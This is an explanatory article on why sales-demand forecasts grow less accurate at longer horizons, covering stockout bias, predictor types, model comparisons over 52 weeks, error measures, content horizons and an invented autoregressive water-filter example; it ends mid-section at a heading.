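# Why sales forecasts become unreliable beyond a few months: missing variables, unforeseen causes and the weighting of predictors

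## What does a sales-demand model forecast, and from what?

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of a product customers will want to buy in a future period. Manufacturers, wholesalers and shops use the estimates to decide what to make, buy and stock. They often have to decide six to twelve months before the sale because factories and suppliers need notice. Forecasters call the time between making a forecast and the period it covers the *forecast horizon*. Accuracy generally falls as the horizon lengthens, though much faster for some products than for others.

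The output is usually a single number, such as 1,100 units in March. It can also be an uncertainty band, which is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, or a full distribution, which gives a probability to every possible level of sales. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen compare these forms in *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of their open textbook, and describe a forecast as an input to a decision. In another chapter, *Error measures*, they point out that a more accurate forecast therefore has no extra value if the factory would have run the same production plan anyway.

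### Demand and recorded sales

A firm wants to forecast demand, meaning what customers would buy if the product were in stock, but its tills record only sales. Sales understate demand when the product is out of stock. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a store that runs out of strawberries at 11 in the morning. Its records show 100 units sold, although customers wanted 200.

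Their data come from the Chinese online grocer Dingdong and cover 863 perishable products in 898 stores, with stock levels recorded hourly. After restocking at 6 a.m., less than 2% of products are out of stock. By 8 p.m. the share is 26%, so the sales records understate evening demand far more than morning demand. A neural network trained on the raw sales figures gave seven-day forecasts that were on average 7.37% too low. The team then estimated the missing demand for each hour and trained the same network on the corrected data. Its forecasts were between 0.6% and 2.8% too high on average, depending on the correction method. The correction removed most of the bias, but the typical error fell only from about 32% of sales to between 29% and 30%.

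If it isn't corrected, the downward bias in the forecast can reinforce itself. A low forecast leads to a small order, the small order sells out earlier, and the next forecast starts from even lower recorded sales. Stockouts also inflate the recorded sales of substitutes, because some shoppers who find a gap on the shelf buy another brand (Fildes, Ma and Kolassa, 2018, *Retail forecasting*). Wecker (1978) showed in *Predicting Demand from Sales Data in the Presence of Stockouts* that the size of the error depends on how often the product runs out, how variable its demand is, and how strongly demand in one period resembles demand in the period before.

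Trapero, Holgado de Frutos and Pedregal (2024) still describe the research on forecasting from such truncated data as very limited. Part of the difficulty is that shops' stock records are often wrong. The best-known public data sets, including the Walmart sales used in M5, a large forecasting competition, do not mark stock-outs, so a day with no sales may mean either that nobody wanted the item or that it was unavailable. Most published accuracy figures therefore measure how well a model forecasts recorded sales.

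### Which decisions need which horizon

Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, describe a retailer's planning calendar. Stores order stock item by item and day by day. Merchants plan promotions in blocks of six to twelve weeks. Reviews of the product range and supplier terms cover 26 or 52 weeks, and the terms commit money for the year ahead. An online clothing seller, by contrast, may rely on one estimate of the whole season's sales and revise it only once, halfway through.

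Manufacturers need their forecasts even earlier. *Tactical sales forecasting using a very large set of macroeconomic indicators* (Sagaert, Aghezzaf and colleagues, 2017) studies a large supplier to a global tire manufacturer. The supplier uses a twelve-month forecast to plan labour, machine capacity and raw materials, and the raw materials take four to six months to arrive. Even an accurate forecast of the next three months can't guide those purchases, because materials ordered today would arrive too late. The firm has to commit money based on forecasts for later months, which tend to be less reliable.

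The quantity being forecast changes with the horizon. A store order requires a figure for one item in one shop, while a supplier agreement requires an annual total for the chain. Retailers later break that total down into promotion blocks, weeks and store orders. When the detailed forecasts do not add up to the plan, the result is surplus stock, markdowns or lost sales.

### Three kinds of predictor

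A *predictor* is any quantity that a model uses to forecast sales. Predictors fall into three kinds according to whether the forecaster knows their values for the period being forecast, which is the important distinction at long horizons.

The first is past sales. They cost nothing to collect, and they show the general level of sales, any trend, and the regular weekly and yearly swings. (Beer in British supermarkets sells best at weekends, in summer and around Christmas.) But they become outdated as the forecast reaches further ahead. A forecast for next month can start from this month's sales, while a forecast for a year from now has to start from figures that will be twelve months old by then.

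Other inputs are *plan variables*, such as prices, promotions and advertising budgets, which the firm sets itself and so knows in advance. They can change sales a great deal. In the Dingdong data, the median promotion multiplied sales by 1.43, and the middle half of promotions multiplied them by between 1.05 and 2.06. Forecasters can treat the dates of holidays and sporting events the same way, because the firm knows them in advance even though it doesn't choose them.

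A plan variable helps only as far ahead as the plan extends. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen illustrate this in *Causal models and predictors* with sixteen years of monthly figures on one product. Advertising and sales in the same month have a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The correlation between sales and the previous month's advertising is zero. If the firm fixes its advertising budget one month ahead, advertising therefore improves the one-month forecast but not the two-month forecast.

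The remaining kind of predictor is outside conditions, such as the weather, the economy and competitors' prices. Nobody at the firm knows their future values, so a forecaster must predict those first. Some outside series reduce this problem because they change before sales do. Housing starts, for example, rise before roofing orders, and Sagaert and colleagues searched 67,851 economic indicators for ones that led the tire supplier's sales. If an indicator leads sales by four months, its published values can be used to forecast sales four months ahead, but a twelve-month forecast would need values that haven't been published yet.

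Fildes and colleagues add causes that appear in no plan or index, such as terror attacks and health scares. In the sales data, these look like random disturbances, except that they affect many products and stores at once.

### Model families

The common families of model differ partly in which of these predictors they can use. *Exponential smoothing* forecasts from a weighted average of past sales in which older months count for less, with optional terms for trend and season. The method is old, but Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a review of the whole field, still rate it as valuable and as less prone than complex methods to overfitting, which means treating noise in the history as a pattern. *Regression* multiplies each predictor by a number, its *weight*, and adds up the results. For the advertising data, the textbook's first equation is sales = 4,241 + 48.77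 × advertising, so a planned budget of 200 gives a forecast of 13,995.

*Boosted trees* add together many small decision trees, which split the data by conditions such as whether the item is on promotion or priced below its usual level. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The leading entries in the M5 competition used LightGBM, a program of this type. *Neural networks* pass the predictors through layers of weighted sums with simple nonlinear steps between them, which lets them fit relationships that nobody specified as an equation.

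The newest family is *pretrained models*, neural networks that have already been trained on large collections of other series and can forecast a firm's sales without training on its data. Iyer and Dabbeeru tested TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Timestral, which the company Mistral released in October 2026. In their tests, Chronos-Bolt used only the sales history. Timestral can also use planned prices and promotions, and TimesFM can too, with an added regression.

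### Testing a forecast

To find out how good a model is, a forecaster has to treat part of the past as if it were still to come. The textbook's advertising example shows the usual procedure, called *rolling-origin* testing. The forecaster fits the model on data up to August 2020 and forecasts September, then adds the actual September figure, refits the model and forecasts October, continuing through August 2021. This gives twelve forecasts, each made only from sales figures the firm would have had at the time. A test from a single date would give only one error at each horizon, which is too few to tell whether a large error came from a bad method or bad luck.

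For longer horizons, the forecaster makes forecasts from each date for one month ahead, two months ahead and so on, and records the errors for each horizon separately. Evidence about long horizons accumulates slowly because two twelve-month forecasts made a month apart share nearly all their history and eleven months of their future, so they hardly count as independent tests. Iyer and Dabbeeru similarly warn that their statistical comparisons have little power, because they had only four to six test windows per data set.

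The test dates must also lie outside the period on which the forecaster chose the model's settings. Iyer and Dabbeeru tried hundreds of changes to the settings of LightGBM and recorded how much each change helped, both on the dates they used to choose settings and on a later period they had set aside. The correlation between the two was 0.05, so improvement on the first set of dates barely predicted improvement on the second.

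The standard benchmark for a sales-demand model is the *naive forecast*, which assumes that sales will equal their latest value or, for seasonal goods, their value in the same season last year. This forecast takes no skill to produce, so a model is useful at a given horizon only if it is more accurate than the naive forecast.

Forecasters put errors on a common scale because errors in units are hard to compare between a product that sells ten a month and one that sells thousands. If a shop sold 9, 12, 10 and 14 lamps in the last four months, forecast 10 for the next month, and then sold 8, the error is 2 lamps.

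- The **percentage error** divides the error by actual sales: 2 / 8 = 25%.
- The **scaled error** divides it by the average miss of the one-month naive forecast over the history. Those misses were 3, 2 and 4 lamps, which average 3, so the scaled error is 2 / 3, or about 0.67.

Percentage errors are easy to understand but can mislead when averaged. If the shop had forecast 8 lamps and sold 10, the same miss of two lamps would have counted as 20%, and if it had sold none, the percentage would have been undefined. Because the same miss counts for more when sales are lower, averaging percentage errors favors forecasts that are too low. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen illustrate this with an ordinary die, whose average roll is 3.5. Forecasting 3.5 every time gives an average percentage error of 71%, while forecasting 2 every time gives 52%, although 2 is a worse estimate of the average roll.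 A common remedy is to add up all the errors, ignoring their signs, and divide by total sales. The 32% and 29% in the Dingdong study were calculated this way.

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed the scaled error as a replacement because it can be calculated even when some months have zero sales. A value of 2 means that the forecasts missed by twice as much, on average, as the one-step naive forecast did on the historical data. At long horizons, such a value doesn't necessarily mean the forecast is poor, because it compares a forecast made many months ahead with a naive forecast made one month ahead. The textbook cites a comparison of competitive methods in which the scaled error was 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data. A fair test of a twelve-month forecast compares it with a naive forecast also made twelve months ahead.

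For slow-moving items that sell on fewer than half of all days, forecasting zero every day gives the smallest average absolute error but is useless for ordering stock. The M5 competition and, later, Iyer and Dabbeeru therefore used a version of the scaled error that squares the misses before averaging and then takes the square root of the ratio. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so forecasting zero every day no longer gives the smallest error.

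### An invented example: the water-filter firm

Real sales mix all the causes of error together. An invented firm makes it possible to look at them one at a time. It sells water filters, 1,000 a month on average after seasonal adjustment, which means after removing the regular pattern of the year. When a month's sales depart from that average, 70% of the departure carries over to the next month. Each month also brings a new random shock, which averages zero, has a standard deviation of 100 units and is unrelated to the shocks before it. As an equation:

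next month's sales = 1,000 + 0.7 × (this month's sales − 1,000) + shock

If the firm sold 1,200 filters this month, its sales were 200 above average. It expects to keep 140 of those extra sales next month, so it forecasts 1,140, whereas the naive forecast would be 1,200. The shock then moves actual sales away from 1,140. If shocks follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, sales will be within 100 filters of the forecast about two-thirds of the time.

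The model's only predictor is the latest month's sales. It includes no promotions or economic index. Unlike any real firm, the firm knows the values 1,000, 0.7 and 100 exactly, and they never change, so its forecast errors come only from the shocks.

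## How fast does accuracy fall as the horizon grows?

For many grocery products, the measured accuracy of sales forecasts is only slightly lower for the last quarter of the coming year than for the first. The difference is larger for heavily promoted products and for models that build each forecast on the one before.

### Groceries over a year

In most of their tests, Iyer and Dabbeeru forecast sales eight weeks ahead, or 28 days ahead on daily data. They then repeated the comparison over 52 weeks, using the daily Walmart sales from M5 and six product categories from Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain with weekly records from 1989 to 1997. They forecast from two dates 26 weeks apart. From each date, they used a model to forecast 13 weeks, fed that forecast back in as if it were actual sales to forecast the next 13, and so on for the full year.

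The table compares the errors of two models in the first and last 13 weeks. LightGBM is the boosted-tree program. The *world model* is a neural network that keeps a running summary of each item and updates it each period using the planned price and promotions. The errors are for single items in single stores and are measured with the squared version of the scaled error, where 1 is roughly the typical error of a one-week naive forecast (one-day for Walmart).

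| Product line | LightGBM, weeks 1–13 | LightGBM, weeks 40–52 | World model, weeks 1–13 | World model, weeks 40–52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen entrees | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.469 | 0.404 |
| Bottled juice | 0.705 | 0.689 | 0.738 | 0.742 |
| Analgesics | 0.696 | 0.683 | 0.697 | 0.686 |
| Cheese | 0.692 | 0.738 | 0.701 | 0.938 |
| Walmart (M5) | 0.849 | 0.908 | 0.823 | 1.000 |
| Snack crackers | 0.622 | 0.683 | 0.691 | 0.890 |
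| Soft drinks | 0.631 | 0.781 | 0.618 | 0.767 |

LightGBM's error rose by 24% for soft drinks and by 7% to 10% for cheese, crackers and the Walmart goods. It fell by about 2% for juice and painkillers and by 18% for frozen entrees.

Promotions may help explain the gap between painkillers and soft drinks, but they can't account for the whole pattern. Dominick's sold 55% of its soft drinks on a deal and only 14% of its painkillers, and soft-drink prices changed in nearly half of all weeks. But the chain also sold 45% of its frozen entrees on a deal, and their error fell more than any other category's.

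Season may account for some of it. The earlier forecast began around the end of May and the later one around the end of November, so the first 13 weeks fall in summer and winter, and the last 13 in spring and autumn. If frozen meals sell more steadily in spring and autumn, their error would drop even as the horizon grew. The starting date also affects the error. When LightGBM forecast all 364 days of Walmart sales at once, its error averaged over all levels of detail was 0.770 from the earlier date and 0.908 from the later one. That 18% difference is more than twice the rise in the table between the first and last quarters of the Walmart year.

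The models in all these forecasts received the prices and promotions that the stores actually ran during the year, which a real planner might not have. A forecast made a year ahead would reach far beyond the merchants' six-to-twelve-week promotion plans and would lack most of this information. The eight-week tests give a rough idea of how much error this could add. When Iyer and Dabbeeru changed LightGBM's inputs to show no planned promotions, its error rose by 0.195 from 0.570 on soft drinks and by 0.075 from 0.657 on analgesics. For soft drinks, removing the promotion plan increased the error more than moving from the first quarter of the year to the last, which added 0.150.

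### The year-ahead error against a naive forecast

A second way to measure the effect of distance is to compare the 52-week test with the eight-week one. On the Dominick's categories, LightGBM's error, averaged over single items, stores and chain totals, was 11% to 33% higher over a year than over eight weeks. The seasonal naive forecast's error also rose, by 17% to 39%, so LightGBM's increase is not clear evidence that distance reduced its accuracy.

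That is odd, because a seasonal naive forecast shouldn't lose accuracy over this range. On weekly data, it normally repeats the figure from the same week last year, whether the forecast is made eight weeks ahead or fifty. Its error can rise only because the tests differ. The eight-week tests covered December 1995 to November 1996, while the year-long tests went back to mid-1995. Scoring a year in one piece also gives more weight to its worst weeks, because the measure squares the errors before averaging them.

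So some of the 11% to 33% is probably unrelated to the horizon. LightGBM did at least as well relative to the naive forecast over the year as it did at eight weeks. Its error was between 45% and 68% of the naive forecast's error at eight weeks, depending on the category, and between 45% and 61% over the year.

### Models that take in their own forecasts

A model can forecast the next 52 weeks directly from the sales known today, or it can work in steps and treat each step's forecast as data for the next. Working in steps lets errors compound. If a model forecasts cheese sales 10% too high for the first quarter, it bases its second-quarter forecast on first-quarter figures that are 10% too high.

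This hurt the world model's accuracy most. The model was more accurate on all seven product lines when it forecast the year directly, and the switch cut its error on cheese from 1.086 to 0.773. LightGBM was more accurate with direct forecasting on only four lines. Iyer and Dabbeeru attribute the difference to the way the world model carries forward a summary of each item based on the sales it takes in, so a wrong forecast stays in the summary.

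They then tried a third design, in which the world model carried its summary through the year using only the planned prices and promotions, not forecasts. This cut the error on the Walmart goods to 0.880, from 1.016 for the stepwise version. But on the Dominick's categories the summary drifted, and the model forecast 1.74 times as much cheese as the stores sold.

This kind of drift can reverse the ranking of two models. The world model and LightGBM were close over eight weeks, but over a year of stepwise forecasting the world model was clearly less accurate in 38 of 72 comparisons and clearly more accurate in 5. *An Adaptive Model Selection Framework for Demand Forecasting under Horizon-Induced Degradation* (González and Parada, 2026) describes the same problem in the M competitions, a long series of public forecasting contests that includes M4 and M5, where the ranking of methods depended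 partly on the horizon. A firm that picks its model by one-month accuracy may therefore pick the wrong one for a twelve-month plan.

One proposed remedy is to project each model's test error forward to the horizon being forecast before choosing between models. In tests on data from Walmart and from the M3, M4 and M5 contests, up to twelve periods ahead, this method picked the best model for a given horizon more often than simpler rules did, but its overall accuracy was statistically no different from that of the best simple rule.

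Tuning LightGBM for the longer horizon didn't help much either. Iyer and Dabbeeru searched again for settings, this time scoring them on 52-week forecasts of the Dominick's categories. The new settings made the forecasts clearly more accurate in 5 comparisons and clearly less accurate in 11.

### Pretrained models over a year

No pretrained model beat LightGBM on any product line in the 52-week test, even though these models had been trained on thousands of other series. The best of them, TimesFM with the plan of prices and promotions, had an error 2% to 39% higher than LightGBM's on the Dominick's categories. The gap was almost the same at eight weeks, at 3% to 41%, so the longer horizon raised both models' errors by about the same proportion.

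For the Walmart goods, by contrast, TimesFM's error was 41% higher than LightGBM's at 28 days and more than double it over 364 days. Chronos-Bolt, which uses only past sales, had a slightly larger error than TimesFM, and both did worse than the seasonal naive forecast.

Timestral failed when given the plan, forecasting between 1.2 and 6.2 times actual sales in the first 13 weeks and between 1.4 and 18.7 times over the year. Part of the error may come from how the testers turned its output, 21 points of a probability distribution, into a single number. They took a weighted average, and in the eight-week tests a few extreme values at the top had already pulled that average far above sales. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to all the pretrained models, because they ran as published while LightGBM had settings tuned to each data set.

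### The revenue of 966 companies

People buy groceries every week, which may make grocery sales unusually easy to forecast. Kim, McCarthy and Lee (2026), in *Forecasting Revenue with Its Customer-Base Drivers*, studied 966 companies in 25 industries, including restaurants, airlines, clothing shops and video services, using the card purchases of about 2.3 million Americans. They trained a neural network for each company on sales from January 2017 to March 2019, then forecast sales for each week from April 2019 to February 2020.

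The network forecasts new customers, repeat orders per customer and average order value, and combines these into a revenue forecast. It feeds each week's forecast into the next for eleven months. Each error is the difference between the forecast and the actual figure, as a percentage of the average of the two. Over the whole period, the weekly revenue forecasts had an average error of 15.5%, and the median company's error was 10.5%.

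Average error rose for every model and every quantity forecast each time Kim and colleagues extended the test, from one quarter up to the full eleven months. But the test periods overlap, so their "two quarters ahead" covers April to September and includes the easier first quarter. Errors in the later months must therefore have risen faster than the averages did.

For about 220 companies with publicly traded shares, they also report the error for each quarter. The network's error on quarterly sales was 4.6% in the first quarter, 4.8% in the second and 5.6% in the third. Stock analysts' forecasts of the same companies' reported revenue missed by 6.4%, 7.2% and 7.4%. Both sets of errors rise slowly, though the network's increase from the first quarter to the second is within sampling error. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because the analysts forecast a different figure with different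 information, and the team removed the tenth of companies where the two errors differed most.

The network's forecasts were still useful for a typical company up to eleven months ahead. The median company's weekly error was 0.95 times its average week-to-week change in sales, so the forecasts were about as accurate as copying last week's sales into this week. The mean across companies was higher, at 1.28, because some companies were very hard to forecast.

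Kim and colleagues asked whether a manager could have spotted those companies beforehand. They measured 21 traits of each company in the training period and used them to predict the size of its later forecast error. Most of the predictive power came from two traits. Companies with more orders were easier to forecast, and those whose sales varied more from week to week were harder. Together, the 21 traits explained about half the variation in error between companies.

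They then sorted the companies into thirds by predicted difficulty. Actual errors averaged 29% in the easiest third, 49% in the middle and 83% in the hardest. These errors are high because each forecast covers only one week's spending by customers who all joined in the same week. Errors differed far more between easy and hard companies than between forecasts made one quarter ahead and three quarters ahead. Forecasts for a small, erratic business are unreliable from the first month, while those for a large, steady one may still be usable at the end of the year.

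The study probably understates how badly long forecasts can go wrong. It includes only companies that were still operating in February 2020, so none of its forecasts missed because a company closed. All the forecasts also start from the same date, and the eleven months that followed were calm. A shock to the whole economy would have affected hundreds of them at once.

### A contest one quarter ahead

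A model can stay equally accurate for a whole quarter and still be barely useful. In the VN1 competition, held in September and October 2024, more than 250 people or teams competed to forecast 13 weeks of sales for more than 15,000 combinations of item and location at online sellers. Each entry's score was its total error, as a share of sales, plus its overall bias, so lower scores were better.

Nicolas Vandeput, who ran the contest, reports the results in the journal Foresight (2025). The winners scored 46.4%. The naive forecast, which repeated the latest week's sales, scored 50.7%, and few entrants beat it. One contestant tested several models, concluded that the naive forecast beat them all, submitted it and came twelfth.

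Vandeput attributes this to the contest's dates. Entrants had sales up to January 1, 2024, and had to forecast January 8 to April 1. The last week of data came after the holiday peak and happened to resemble the following months. A twelve-week moving average still included Christmas sales, so it forecast far too much and scored 80.5%. He thinks the naive forecast would have done much worse had the contest started a few weeks later, and that it is generally too easy to beat to be a good benchmark.

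His explanation is convincing, but it also limits what the contest can show about models. Entrants had past sales and prices but no record of stockouts, and the contest data did not include promotions. Without those predictors and with only one starting date, the best entry beat a forecast that takes no skill by about 8%.

Elsewhere in Foresight, Paul Goodwin recalls a 2013 article in which Steve Morlidge found that many forecasts at two consumer-goods suppliers were less accurate than the naive forecast. Shortening the horizon won't make such forecasts reliable, because they are already unreliable one period ahead.

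### Single items and totals

Surveys of working forecasters also show item-level errors that hardly rise over a quarter. Chaman Jain of St. John's University published retail benchmarks drawn from five years of surveys by the Institute of Business Forecasting, a trade body:

| Level of detail | One month ahead | Two months ahead | One quarter ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single item | 30% | 34% | 33% |
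| Category | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Total | 9% | 9% | 8% |

The figures are undated but probably several years old, because they come from an answer to a question about users of JDA's forecasting software, and JDA changed its name to Blue Yonder in 2020.

The first row may be flat because most of the error on a single item is chance. If a shop sells one or two packets of something a week, its weekly forecast will often be off by a packet, just as often for a week next quarter as for next week. Adding up many items cancels much of this chance error but leaves the errors that the items share, such as a wrong estimate of the category's growth. Shared errors have more time to build up at longer horizons, which would fit the rise in the category row from 18% to 25%.

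The bottom row doesn't fit, since shared errors should show up most clearly in the total. But the data are too limited to support much interpretation. Jain pooled the surveys because each had few observations, and nothing indicates that the same companies reported at all three horizons. Goodwin raises a similar worry about an older survey, in which average errors appeared to have grown from about 15% to 24% over two decades. Only 86 of the 480 questionnaires were returned, and the companies had measured their own accuracy.

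Sales forecasts made up to a year ahead can be much more accurate for groups of products than for single ones. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2025) tests forecasts of daily hygiene product sales up to 365 days ahead, using records from a large chain in South-East Europe that plans once a year. The LightGBM model explained only about half the variation in a product's daily sales in a store. Its error was 6.9% when revenue was summed by product group and pricing zone, but averaged 23.1% for single products.

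The figures are good because days when the forecast was too high offset days when it was too low. That makes them useful for deciding how much to buy for the year, but they are little help to a store manager who has to fill a shelf on a particular Tuesday next March. The revenue figures also leave out the error a planner would make in predicting prices, because Hobor and colleagues multiplied the forecast quantities by the prices the shops actually charged.

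### Where "a few months" is right

In these tests, forecast errors for established products with long sales records grow gradually, typically by less than 25% over a one-year horizon, with no sudden drop in accuracy after a few months. Some errors barely change. A supermarket can use a model to plan next year's painkiller purchases about as well as next quarter's.

The phrase fits better where useful predictors are no longer available. Soft drink sales at Dominick's depended so heavily on deals that a forecast reaching past the promotion calendar would lose much of its accuracy at once. The merchants' planning cycle sets that limit at six to twelve weeks.

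For new products, even a few months is an optimistic horizon for a reliable forecast. In the eight-week tests, Iyer and Dabbeeru separately examined items first sold less than six months earlier. LightGBM's error on these items was 1.5 to 5.9 times its error on the full product range, depending on the data set. Some of that gap arises because the errors are scaled using each item's history, and a short history makes the scaling unreliable. Even these items had some sales to learn from, and the study included no forecasts for products that had never been sold.

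Changes in the product range make the same problem worse at long horizons. About 30% of the products in the South-East European data disappeared during the training period, and another 10% were new in the test year. The LightGBM results cover only products that sold in both periods, and a buyer who commits money a year ahead doesn't know which products those will be.

The slow rise in error also reflects years in which nothing dramatic happened. Goodwin lists trade wars and tariffs, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine as three shocks that shook supply chains within two decades. The test by Kim and colleagues stopped in February 2020, just before COVID-19 disrupted them. If it had run for three more months, the restaurants, airlines and cinemas in the sample would have produced a very different curve. A forecast for the whole of next year is more likely to run into such an event than a forecast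 for next month, because it covers twelve months instead of one.

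## Why would errors grow even if the model were correct?

The invented water-filter firm leaves nothing out of its model and knows the model's one weight exactly. Its forecasts are still less accurate for more distant months, because more shocks occur before those months.

After a month with sales of 1,200, the firm forecasts 1,140 for next month, as before, then 1,098 for the second month and 1,069 for the third. By the twelfth month, only 3 of the 200 extra filters are left in the forecast. The lecture notes *Forecasting the AR(1) Time Series Model* derive the general rule, which for this firm and a horizon of h months is:

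forecast = 1,000 + 0.7^h × (this month's sales − 1,000)

One month ahead, the error is simply next month's shock, with a standard deviation of 100. Two months ahead, the firm misses all of the second month's shock and the 70% of the first month's shock that survives. The shocks are unrelated to each other, so their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

- One month ahead: 100² = 10,000, a standard deviation of 100.
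- Two months ahead: 100² + 70² = 14,900, a standard deviation of 122.
- Three months ahead: 100² + 70² + 49² = 17,301, a standard deviation of 132.

Each further month adds less to the forecast error. The error's standard deviation reaches 139 at six months and levels off at 140, the standard deviation of monthly sales around their average of 1,000. About four-fifths of the rise comes in the first three months.

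The decline looks much steeper when measured by the share of the variance in sales that the model explains, which is 49% at one month, 24% at two, 12% at three and 1% at six. The typical miss grows by only 39% between the first month and the sixth, but current sales are almost no help in predicting sales six months ahead.

### The content horizon

Galbraith (1999), in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, defined a measure of how far ahead a model is still worth using. It compares the model with a forecaster who always quotes the average of past values:

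forecast content = 1 − (model's mean squared error ÷ mean squared error of quoting the average)

A content of 0.49 means that the model's squared error is 49% lower than that of forecasting the average. The *content horizon* is the point from which the content is zero or less, so forecasting the average is at least as accurate as using the model.

For the water-filter firm, the content is 0.7 raised to the power 2h. It approaches zero without reaching it, so strictly speaking the firm has no content horizon. Galbraith uses a threshold for such cases. The 5% content horizon is the last horizon at which the content is at least 5%. For the filter firm that is four months, since the content is 5.8% in month four and 2.8% in month five. It is three months with a 10% threshold.

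A real firm would have to estimate the average and the 70% from its own records, which reduces accuracy somewhat. At long horizons, the forecast content can even fall slightly below zero, because the model needs more estimates than the average does. The effect is small. If the filter firm had five years of monthly data, its twelve-month error would be 146 units instead of 140 by Galbraith's formula, and quoting its five-year average would work equally well.

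A forecast beyond the content horizon can still be accurate enough to use. The filter firm's twelve-month error is about 14% of average sales, which may be fine for ordering raw materials. Knowing how sales have recently departed from their average no longer helps at that range, but the average and any regular seasonal pattern are as useful as before. For many groceries these probably account for most of the accuracy, which would help explain why errors rose so little in the 52-week test.

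### How far ahead economists forecast

Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, estimated content horizons for 19 American and Canadian economic series, using data from 1969 to early 2004. They forecast each series from its own past, from a few factors that summarize up to 229 other series, and from combinations of the two. They then checked about eighty published studies to see how far ahead other economists had forecast the same quantities.

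The table shows three of the American series. The content horizon is the 5% version for the best method tested. The third column gives the median of the longest horizons in each study.

| US series | Content horizon | Longest horizon, median study | Longest horizon, any study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in real GDP | 1 quarter | 8 quarters | 40 quarters |
| Growth in industrial production | 1 month | 36 months | 36 months |
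| Inflation | More than 36 months | 24 months | 40 quarters |

The comparison is rough because the studies did not all define the series the same way, but the gap for GDP and industrial production is too wide to be explained by those differences. Many economists were publishing forecasts at horizons where, by these estimates, the long-run average growth rate would have been as accurate.

Galbraith and Tkacz do not consider this a mistake in itself. Someone may need a figure for two years ahead even if a model cannot improve on the average, and the published forecasts may have been close to the average anyway. They compare it to asking a weather forecaster for the temperature on a date a year from now, who would give the usual temperature for that date. They suggest that economists should likewise make clear when a forecast rests on the long-run average.

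Long content horizons may be overstated. If inflation moved to a different average partway through the period, its departures from the overall average would last for years and look like persistence. Galbraith and Tkacz warn that such shifts may have exaggerated their horizons for inflation.

Adding predictors doesn't necessarily extend how far ahead a forecast is useful. In *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices*, Brisson, Campbell and Galbraith (2003) condensed many economic series into a few indices and used them to forecast growth in output and investment. The indices improved accuracy at short horizons, but they found no evidence that the maximum useful horizon had lengthened.

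None of these series measures a firm's sales, and the short horizons in the table are for growth rates. The level of GDP twelve months ahead is easy to forecast to within a few percent in an ordinary year, because it is this year's GDP plus a small change. A firm has to estimate its content horizon for the quantity it uses in planning. Galbraith points out that even for the same series, a one-year horizon in annual figures does not imply a twelve-month horizon in monthly figures.

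### Sales with no fixed average

The filter firm's error levels off because its sales keep returning to 1,000. Sales of some products don't return to a fixed level. If 100% of each month's departure carried over to the next, every shock would change the level of sales permanently. Statisticians call such a series a *random walk*, and its best forecast is the naive one.

Every shock now adds its full size to the forecast error, however early it arrives. The variance of the error after h months is h times the one-month variance, so the standard deviation grows without limit, in proportion to the square root of the horizon. It is 141 units at two months, 245 at six and 346 at twelve.

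Errors grow even faster if the trend drifts. Suppose sales follow a random walk whose monthly growth also changes at random, with a standard deviation of 10 units. If growth rises by 10 units next month, sales in month twelve will be 110 units higher than otherwise, because the increase adds 10 units in each of the following eleven months.

The table gives the standard deviation of the error for several such firms. Each has monthly shocks of 100 units and knows its own model exactly.

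| How much of a departure carries over | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 70% (the filter firm) | 100 | 132 | 139 | 140 | 140 |
| 90% | 100 | 157 | 194 | 220 | 229 |
| 100% (random walk) | 100 | 173 | 245 | 346 | None |
| 100%, with drifting growth | 100 | 175 | 256 | 413 | None |

The five firms' forecast errors are similar one month ahead. A planner who looked only at those errors could not tell that one firm's error at the end of the year will be four times another's.

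Planners also make mistakes by applying the square-root rule to every forecast. *An inappropriate prediction interval* (1990), a note in the International Journal of Forecasting, says it is a misconception that multiplying the one-month error by the square root of the horizon is generally valid. The rule is correct in theory only for a random walk. At the filter firm, it would give an error of 346 units at twelve months instead of the true 140, making the uncertainty band about two and a half times as wide as it should be.

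If a seasonal product's sales each month equal those of the same month last year plus a new shock, the best forecast is the seasonal naive one. The textbook section *Prediction intervals* gives the formula for its error. With monthly data, the error is the same at every horizon from one to twelve months, then rises by 41% for months 13 to 24 because those forecasts include shocks from two years.

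### A small error in the growth rate

So far the firms have known their own growth rate. A real firm has to estimate it, and a small mistake compounds. Suppose sales start at 1,000 and grow by 1% a month, but the firm assumes 1.5%. Its forecast for next month is only 5 units too high, which nobody will notice among shocks of 100. After twelve months the firm forecasts 1,196 instead of 1,127, an excess of 6%. After two years the excess is 13%.

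Mistakes of this size are hard to avoid. If sales are a random walk with steady growth, the firm's best estimate of that growth is the average monthly change over its history. With five years of data and shocks of 100 units, this average has a standard error of 13 units a month, more than the 10 units by which sales are growing at the start. Reducing the standard error to 5 units would take 400 months of data, or 33 years.

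*Prediction intervals* gives the error of a forecast that extends the average past growth:

standard deviation = 100 × √(h × (1 + h/T))

Here T is the number of months of history, and the term h/T accounts for the error in estimating monthly growth from that history. This error hardly matters at one month. At twelve months, it raises the standard deviation from 346 to 379 units with five years of data and to 424 with two years. The effect grows with the horizon because the firm adds the same mistaken growth estimate for every month it forecasts.

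Using only the most recent growth is riskier. For series whose growth drifts, *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) gives the forecast as the latest value, plus the latest month's growth multiplied by the number of months ahead, plus the changes in growth that the model predicts. If a lucky month makes growth look 20 units higher than it is, the multiplication adds 240 units to the twelve-month forecast. The forecast will be far too high unless the predicted changes in growth offset most of that.

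### Two ways to reach a distant month

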